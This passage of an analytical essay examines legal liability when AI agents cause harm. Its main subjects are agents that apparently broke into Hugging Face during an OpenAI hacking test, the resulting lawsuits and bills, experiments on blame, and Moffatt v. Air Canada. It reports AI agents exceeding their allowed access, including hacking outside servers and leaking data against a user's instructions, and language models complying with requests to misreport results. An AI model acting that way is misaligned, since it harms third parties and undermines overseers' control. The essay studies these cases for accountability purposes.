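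OpenAI did want the agents to break into systems, since the test measured how well they could exploit security flaws, but only systems set up for the test. The offence is unauthorised access, so intending to attack systems one has permission to attack isn't enough to meet its intent requirement.

No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks into a system without human direction, according to The Indian Express. On 5 August a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim against Perplexity under the federal act. Perplexity's agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts, but they were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on cases where the person or company behind the agent never wanted the access.

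Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law on 29 September. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The allegation about the agents raises the same problem as a learning agent's written plan in a contract case, because a court would need a legal basis for treating the agents' knowledge as the company's.

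The allegation about the staff is more promising. Wilful blindness means, roughly, suspecting a fact and deliberately not confirming it. LASST would need evidence that someone at OpenAI suspected the agents would enter other companies' systems and chose not to find out. Evidence that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous in general wouldn't be enough. It might show recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, but the hacking laws generally require more.

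### Whether OpenAI was negligent

Negligence doesn't require intent, so it avoids this problem, but each of its elements raises questions of its own.

It is easy to argue that a company testing agents' hacking skills should take care to keep them out of other people's computers. The type of loss is a bigger obstacle to establishing a legal duty. Much of the cost of a break-in is the time staff spend investigating it and repairing the damage, which a court might treat as pure economic loss.

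To establish breach, a claimant might start with OpenAI's decision to run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out high-risk hacking. OpenAI says it left them off to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason, since a test with the filters on would have partly measured the filters. But without them, OpenAI depended more heavily on its other safeguards, isolation and monitoring.

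The evidence about monitoring is worse for OpenAI. According to Axios, an internal team noticed around the end of May that agents were going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

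It is fair to warn against hindsight, because a court should judge the decision by what OpenAI knew in June. Learned Hand's formula helps show how much the warnings mattered. Suppose that pausing the test to investigate would have cost $100,000, and that a break-in at another company would cost $5 million. The pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. Before anyone had seen an agent go online without permission, OpenAI could reasonably have thought the reduction would be smaller. That estimate is much harder to defend after two warnings within about a month.

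I think these warnings are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was careless and that somebody there is morally to blame. But it would be unfair to blame mainly the people on call. Like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, they were closest to the machine when it went wrong, but they may not have known what the other team had seen a month before. Whoever designed the test should have made sure they received such reports and told them when to stop.

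Causation is easier to investigate than in many AI cases, because OpenAI ran the whole test and has the records. Still, the claimant would have to show that a careful response in June would have prevented the break-in in July. That response might have meant only watching the agents more closely. OpenAI could also argue that others share responsibility, such as the maker of the outside software whose flaw helped the agents get online.

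### What OpenAI could foresee, and what everyone can foresee now

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had isolated its test environment from the internet, which is good evidence that it foresaw the general danger. The judge in Holbrook's case reasoned similarly about Prodomax, which had put up walls to stop workers crossing between zones.

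Bonta also relies on other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are losses of control reported by the company itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. An incident in June that OpenAI knew about would help show that it could have foreseen the one in July, but an incident in September would not. If OpenAI's agents attacked someone in May and the company failed to notice, that would be evidence of poor monitoring.

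Other developers have since reported similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had breached three companies' systems since April. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, after an outside evaluator mistakenly gave the model internet access. Experts told The Indian Express that if such incidents become more frequent, it could be easier to argue that they were foreseeable.

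Publicity mainly affects what other companies ought to know. A smaller developer that has never had an incident might have pleaded ignorance in June, but it would be hard to do so now, at least for the same kind of test. This gives companies a reason to read one another's reports. OpenAI's knowledge of its own incidents counts against it whether or not it publishes them, which weakens the worry that holding published warnings against a company will encourage silence. Some of the worry remains, because a claimant can find a published report much more easily than an internal one.

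A developer who could have foreseen a harm isn't necessarily negligent, since they may still have taken reasonable care. But publicity raises the standard of reasonable care, because a precaution that once seemed excessive may look obvious six months later.

It may also lead courts to expect more of victims. If everyone knows that agents may attack, a defendant can argue that the victim should have had better defences. OpenAI and other technology leaders have signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Lotz reports that LASST, in its complaint, treats this as shifting the burden of OpenAI's unsafe decisions onto others. The advice is sensible, but it shouldn't reduce the responsibility of a company that lets its own agents attack someone.

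### When the victim is a stranger

OpenAI was running a hacking test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A harder example is one where the user only wanted an everyday task done. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a paper with such an example. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, retells it. A woman asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent needs her data, but the server holding it is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information. Its recorded reasoning shows that it recognised this as a serious step and would normally have checked with her, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

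The people whose information leaked have never dealt with the woman, the company that supplied her agent or the developer of the underlying model. The developer has never heard of the server's owner and doesn't know this particular agent exists. A duty of care usually depends on the parties being closely enough connected that one should have the other in mind. Courts have sometimes recognised duties between strangers, but an agent that moves between several companies' systems can harm almost anyone.

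Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally we describe it. In May, a supplier could have foreseen that an agent might do something harmful to finish its task, but probably not that a class-booking agent might commit a cyberattack. After July, a supplier can no longer say that nobody imagined an agent would hack a stranger to complete a task. But it can fairly reply that OpenAI's agents were strong hackers with a safeguard removed, and that it had no reason to expect the same from an agent that books classes. That reply is weaker if the supplier knew its agent ran on a model with similar abilities.

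The leak might also have several causes, including the woman's instruction, a gap in the supplier's safety rules and something the model learned in training. To separate them, a victim would need training data, logs and code that belong to other companies, whereas in the Hugging Face case most of that evidence is in one place.

The agent's reasoning would help the victims in one respect, because it shows that the agent could recognise a decision that needed the user's approval. A rule requiring it to stop and wait might therefore have worked. Missing a yoga class because of such a rule would be a minor loss. This supports a claim against whoever left the rule out, provided a court accepts that they owed strangers a duty.

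### Who has sued

Hugging Face has the clearest claim to compensation, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. He has also said he fears that attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable will spread. The two companies investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence, which may be worth more to Hugging Face than a lawsuit. If OpenAI was negligent, the lack of a lawsuit from Hugging Face doesn't create a responsibility gap, because OpenAI could still be liable. But someone else would have to take the question to court.

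| Who sued OpenAI | When | What the suit asks for | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | 29 September 2026 | An order against unauthorised access and unfair practices, without damages | No reported ruling by early December |
| Florida's attorney general | June 2026, with a new motion on 28 September | An order against developing new models without independent safeguards and approval | Motion pending in mid-November |
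| California's attorney general | 16 November 2026 | Orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrender of profits | Allegations only, with no ruling |

LASST says it can sue because the break-in forced it to divert staff and money (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). This is a weak connection to the harm, and OpenAI will probably challenge it. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It uses the hacking law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, so it has to deal with the problem of intent. Its argument that OpenAI's practices were unfair may avoid that problem.

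The order LASST wants has the same difficulty. Part of it would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing in July, the company could break into someone else's systems in the same way without clearly disobeying that part. An order about how OpenAI tests its agents would be more useful.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Dickinson Wright reports that the company points to its technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model that failed its safety standards. These are good reasons to think that OpenAI took the break-in seriously, but they don't show that it took reasonable care beforehand.

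Florida's suit predates the break-in and mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children. Its claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*). The Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". In its September motion, the state adds the break-in as evidence that OpenAI can't control its models. It also argues that the company's leaders, by asking governments to intervene, have in effect asked the state to "tie them to the mast" (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)).

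The motion treats a call for regulation almost as a confession, but an executive can consistently believe that the whole industry needs stricter rules and that his own company is reasonably careful by current standards. Altman's statement at the United Nations is more useful to Florida, because a court could ask whether OpenAI met the standard he described. He said the company "should not train models" unless it can make an extremely strong case that humans can keep control of them. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the entire industry. Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have force outside Florida even if the state wins.

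California's suit deals with the break-in most directly. It combines the Unfair Competition Law with public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI defendants for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If both defendants were liable for one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring a penalty of $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the break-in, the penalty would be about $3.5 million. Orders to change how OpenAI runs its tests, or to give up profits, could cost the company much more.

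OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). This may be a reason to prefer general rules to lawsuits against one company. But it would be an awkward argument in a negligence case, because a problem that every major developer has identified is foreseeable.

### Three proposals in Congress

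Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy designed their AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with the problem of intent. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. It would also make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

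The standard for developers is close to negligence. OpenAI plainly knew its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did so, and a court would only have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. The standard for operators is less clear, because an agent can't be reckless in the way a person can. Hawley's own description, of making users liable for reckless deployment, makes more sense (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). On that reading, whoever ran the class-booking agent would probably not be liable unless they knew it might attack a server and ran it anyway.

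Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and the people their agents harm. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The strangers in the Singapore example would struggle mainly to prove duty and causation, so how much the bill would help them depends on what they would still have to prove about each.

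A third proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, this would be strict liability, and OpenAI would have to pay for a break-in even if it had run the test with proper care. None of the three proposals is law.

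Many Republicans object that such rules would slow American companies while China develops its own AI. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed the need to compete, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. The objection is stronger against a ban on developing new models than against a duty to pay for damage, because a company under a liability rule can keep developing if the benefits exceed the harm it causes. An American rival or hospital that its agents break into also matters to the country's competitiveness.

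Another objection is that existing law may be enough. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the common law can apply old principles to new situations, and that consumer protection law could also help. But he agreed that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The Business Times warns that strict liability creates a moral hazard, because a company that tested its agent thoroughly would owe the same as one that didn't. That holds for any one accident, but the careful company would owe less overall if its testing prevented some. If each break-in costs $5 million and better testing prevents two a year, the company would owe $10 million less a year. The objection is stronger when a company can't afford to pay for the largest losses, since it then has little to gain from preventing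 them.

Criminal penalties for developers need more justification than compensation does. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison if they fail to develop responsibly. By Danaher's standard, they would deserve prison if they were reckless or grossly negligent, but the bill as MeriTalk describes it could also apply to a developer who only had reason to know of a danger. I think it would be better to keep prison for people who knew about the danger and ignored it, and use the lower standard for compensation.

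A rule based on what developers know could also discourage them from testing, because a company that never measures its agents' hacking abilities can claim it didn't know they were dangerous. The words "had reason to know" partly solve this problem, especially now that the publicity about Hugging Face has given any developer of a capable agent a reason to check.

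## Experiments on how people blame and delegate to machines

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, psychologists Carro and Lagnado (2026) presented nearly 700 people in the UK and the US with a case much like the Hugging Face break-in. In the story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

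Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. The ratings were separate, so people could blame the AI heavily without blaming Henry less.

### When the agent chooses the means

In the first study, 50 people judged the AI to be the main cause, giving it an average rating of 80 against 42 for Henry. They also blamed it more, by 78 to 45. The effect sizes were 0.78 for causation and 0.66 for blame. An effect size here is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied between people. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

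In the second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much Henry decided:

| What happened | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The last two rows are almost identical, which is odd because in the last version Henry asked for nothing and only told the AI that he needed funds for a political campaign. But these are averages, and individual ratings of Henry's blame varied so widely that some people must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

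The third study swapped the roles. When an AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, people rated Henry's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. They also blamed Henry more than the AI for setting the same vague goal (50 compared with 26). So people blame machines, but less than they blame humans for the same conduct.

The fourth study added a developer who had skipped security tests that, according to experts, could have revealed the problem. When the AI chose to hack, people rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36. They rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Henry's blame was lower than in the second study, even though in this version he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI did not change significantly.

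In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell to 28, although his actions were the same. A lawyer might therefore reduce the blame on a user just by describing the technology in more detail. But comparisons between the studies are less reliable than comparisons within a study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited each group separately and the later groups were several years older on average.

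### When a vague goal is convenient

Nothing in the story suggests that Henry wanted anyone to break the law, but other people may set a vague goal to profit from dishonesty without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60.

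The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some of those using a machine wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it shows 1, report 6". Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
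|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting a broad goal | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as honest under each method as people in the first experiment.

About 5 in 100 people cheated when they did the reporting themselves, but about 85 in 100 did when they only had to set a goal for a machine with a dial. People were randomly assigned, so those with the dial are unlikely to have been less honest to begin with. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial gave them plausible deniability, since they never had to say what the machine should report.

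A vague goal can therefore let a principal profit from conduct they never ordered, so a principal who calls the harm unintended isn't always innocent. In some of these cases the agent may not have misread its goal at all, because the principal specified only profit but was happy for the machine to lie to get it. Vagueness may also reduce the blame a principal receives. People rated Henry's blame at 87 when he ordered the hack and 50 when he left the means open.

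We shouldn't treat every vague instruction as a disguised request for misconduct. Heyneman, for example, lost money when his agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos. It is more suspicious when a principal turns down an easy way to require honesty, as people did when they moved the dial away from accuracy, or finds out where the profit came from and lets the agent carry on. The company in the Law Commission's example, whose AI learned that false statements sell more investments, would look much worse if it had avoided reading the messages because it suspected they were false.

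The developer may share the blame, since it chooses which settings to offer. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

People behaved more honestly when they had to put their instructions into words. In a third study, about a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Many human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, even though they earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a similar experiment about tax, the models complied less often, but still more often than people did.

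These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the experiments still show that a principal who delegates to a machine can lose the safeguard of an employee who says no. The best substitute found in the experiments was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the principal's own instructions. That is hard to do in general, because someone has to anticipate each kind of dishonesty.

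### Blaming the driver or the car

Experiments on cars have had conflicting results about whether people blame the human or the machine more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about cases where a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. They surveyed almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, however, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was.

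The two results may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine sharing control of a car, whereas Franklin and colleagues compared an automated vehicle with a human driver. A human who shares control may seem to have failed twice, by making a mistake and by not correcting the machine's mistake.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at what a driver could have done. They told 250 people about Robyn, whose car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly signals Robyn to take over. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn is paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming before the signal.

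Participants held Robyn far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that distraction made Robyn less able to avoid the crash, but this didn't lead them to hold Robyn less responsible or the manufacturer more so. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. Beckers and colleagues think it may be unreasonable, because supervising automation makes anyone's attention drift.

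This criticism is stronger for some versions than for others. A driver who chooses to read the news is less able to take over because of that choice, so we can blame them indirectly, as we blame a drunk driver. This reasoning applies less easily to a driver whose mind wanders, yet people held both drivers about equally responsible.

People may blame someone merely because that person could have taken control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, compared AI systems with and without a manual mode. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car, safer than human drivers, that swerved into traffic and severely injured two people. They condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use. They still judged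 the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so than when there was no manual mode. Stories about robot surgery, X-rays and investments gave similar results.

People blamed the manufacturer more here than in Robyn's case, probably because Robyn's car needed supervision and this one didn't. It seems unfair to blame the owner more, since the car was the safer driver and letting it drive was sensible. Blaming the owner more also gives manufacturers a bad incentive to include a manual mode, which could reduce their share of the blame even if nobody could use it in time. They could easily sell this feature, since most people in another of the experiments wanted a manual mode even if it raised the price by 10% and the car drove better without it.

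### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Since an AI system isn't a legal person, jurors who blame it have to shift that blame to someone else or drop it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

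About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They then had to reassign the AI's share, and in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it, they gave some to the victim, the user or both instead of giving it all to the company. Often they had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could account for this, the victim or the user still ended up with more than a proportional share.

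One participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could not be given a share, the participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each defendant paid only for its own share, the company would owe $30,000 under the second division, compared with $55,000 if it had taken on all of the AI's fault. If the user had no money, the victim would receive only the company's $30,000.

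Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The victim could then collect the full $75,000 from the company, but would still lose the $25,000 that reflects their own share of the fault. The proposal would therefore protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

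The experiment can't show that removing the AI caused all of these changes, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included. Some people may have changed their minds anyway. Giving more fault to the user isn't always a mistake either, since the user may have been careless.

### Whether blaming the machine widens the gap

On one reading, these experiments show that blaming machines makes responsibility gaps worse, because blame that belongs to people goes to a machine that can't pay compensation or be punished. One of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data and assigned no separate blame to the company that deployed it. Blaming the machine would also widen Danaher's retribution gap.

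On the other reading, people already have someone to blame. Those who blamed Henry's AI also blamed its developer, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results go against the idea of a responsibility gap. Some people seem to treat the machine's fault as its maker's. Another mock juror wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

Whether blaming an AI reduces the blame on a company may depend on how people are asked to assign blame. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, these people blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Moral blame needn't add up to 100%, so we can blame a machine and still blame the company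 fully. A jury that has to divide fault into percentages can't do this, so blaming the machine is more likely to reduce the blame on a company in court than in ordinary moral judgment.

The second reading also has a weakness, because the developer in Henry's story had skipped important tests, and few philosophers would deny that a careless developer is to blame. To test Matthias's claim, we would need to ask people about a developer who took every reasonable precaution. The manual-mode experiments come closer to this. As Dinerstein describes it, their story doesn't mention any carelessness by the manufacturer, and people still judged the manufacturer liable for the damage. But they may have thought it should pay without thinking it was to blame.

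Most of the experiments on blame used short written stories about imaginary harm. The stories stated as fact things that would be disputed in court. For example, participants read that Henry's AI "took the initiative", which may have encouraged them to hold it responsible. They didn't hear from lawyers or meet a victim, and they might judge differently if they knew someone like Ana. The dice experiments measured real dishonesty, but participants stood to gain only a few cents from it.

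Even perfect surveys would measure only whom people blame. Whom it is fair to blame is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about how much surveys help answer it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* contrasts two views. On the first, people are responsible because they meet conditions such as control and knowledge, and our reactions are at best a guide to whether they do. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Surveys matter more on Strawson's view, but his followers usually add that a reaction must be fitting. Without that condition, small children would be responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Someone who holds either view can therefore accept that most people blame Robyn for daydreaming and still think they are wrong to.

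## Moffatt v. Air Canada and California's AB 316: barring the defence that the AI acted alone

A company that blames its own AI system in a legal dispute is usually trying to avoid paying. Air Canada seemed to try this before a British Columbia tribunal and lost in February 2024. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

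### The chatbot's wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

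In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any other page.

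Later accounts, including those in The Business Times and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), present "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, but the phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. The airline argued more broadly that it was not liable for what its representatives tell customers. That argument would have been bad even if the chatbot had been a person, because it would also free a company from liability for what its human staff say.

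Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. He seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt ten dollars.

### What a small-claims ruling can establish

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and lose by. Many negligence claims fail when the loss is purely financial, as Moffatt's was. This one succeeded because Moffatt was the airline's customer, and Rivers held that a company owes its customers reasonable care over what it tells them. That reasoning wouldn't help a stranger harmed by an agent that told them nothing.

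The ruling also gives other companies little idea of how much care is enough. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found the airline careless mainly because it couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A company with good records of testing and correcting its chatbot might do better. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. It may be an even smaller step, since nobody established whether this chatbot was pre-programmed too.

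The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. This is fair, although the tribunal exists to settle small disputes quickly and informally. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with an employee representing the airline and Moffatt representing themself. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy, so the ruling doesn't settle whether suitable terms would have protected it. The case is a good illustration of how weak it sounds to say that the AI acted alone, but it isn't much of a precedent.

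### The excuse that California removed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers every company from the developer to the deployer, as well as individual users. The bill defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program with one fixed rule, like the one in the flash crash, may fall outside this definition, but its owner could hardly claim that it acted autonomously.

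Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified this, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

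No defendant was known to have won by blaming an autonomous AI. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final vote, calls AB 316 "largely preemptive". Defendants in AI cases had instead relied on arguments such as free speech and the federal law that protects online platforms. The bill does not affect those arguments.

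The defence could still have become important because of how courts treat causation. If a company carelessly leaves a gate unlocked and a vandal walks in and starts a fire, a court may decide that the vandal's choice, not the unlocked gate, was the legal cause of the damage. Without AB 316, a developer could argue that its AI system's choice was likewise an independent cause.

The analysis gives the example of a fictional company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips several recommended safety checks and doesn't properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by saying that the software decided to accelerate. The pedestrian wins if she proves that careless testing caused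 her injury.

Now suppose the company had carried out every recommended check, including tests at road closures, and found nothing wrong. AB 316 would still bar it from arguing that the AI acted alone, but it could show that it took reasonable care, and the pedestrian's negligence claim would fail. She might still have a claim for a defective product, but AB 316 did not create that claim. TechNet was therefore wrong to complain that the bill would impose strict liability, at least in its final version.

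It will sometimes be hard to tell the forbidden argument from a permitted one, because a developer who says "nobody could have foreseen what the AI did" may rely on the same evidence as one who says "the AI did it by itself". According to the analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The most natural reading is that defendants may show what they could have known but may not blame the AI. If so, the manufacturer in Matthias's argument, who could not have predicted what a learning machine would do, keeps its best defence.

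### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

AB 316 also doesn't help a claimant who has to prove intent. In the original version of Singapore's class-booking example, from IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the user, Alice, has told her agent to ask before it does anything high-impact or opens sensitive data that she hasn't authorised, but it hacks a cloud provider's server anyway. When an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its conduct as carrying out the intention of whoever gave them. Here the agent acted against Alice's instructions, and nobody at the company that supplied it wanted a break-in.

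*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests two ways round this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could stop looking for intent and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Contract law already works somewhat like this, since a court looks at what a reasonable person would take someone to mean, not at their private thoughts.

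They argue mainly that requirements of intent exist largely to protect human freedom. In American law, for example, public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Otherwise people might be too frightened of lawsuits to join public debate. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened. But the people who would have to pay for the harm do have freedom, and they might hold back a useful product. This concern is more serious when the penalty is prison rather than compensation.

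The first approach would treat the break-in by Alice's agent as intentional, because the point of breaking in was to gain access. Under the second, the supplier would be liable if it hadn't checked whether the agent obeyed instructions or tended to break the law. Alice would probably not be liable, because she took the precautions we could expect of a non-technical user. However, Ayres and Balkin also compare people who use AI to principals, who can be liable for what their agents do on their behalf. Taken alone, that comparison might make Alice liable despite her care. They allow the standard to be negligence, strict liability or something stricter than ordinary care, depending on the context, so their theory doesn't settle how much she owes.

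Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), would have courts consider five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional.

| Factor | How it applies to Alice's agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong, because it chose to hack the server without anyone suggesting it |
| Goal persistence | Strong, because it looked for another way when the server was down |
| Inducing people to rely on it | Weak, because the victims had never dealt with it |
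| Opacity | Mixed, because it recorded its reasoning, but the record may not show the real cause |
| Deployment context | Mixed, because it handled everyday bookings but had access to personal data |

These factors support treating the break-in as intentional, at least in a claim for compensation. Gervais and Nay stress that the answer can differ between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. People and companies would remain responsible, each according to what they controlled.

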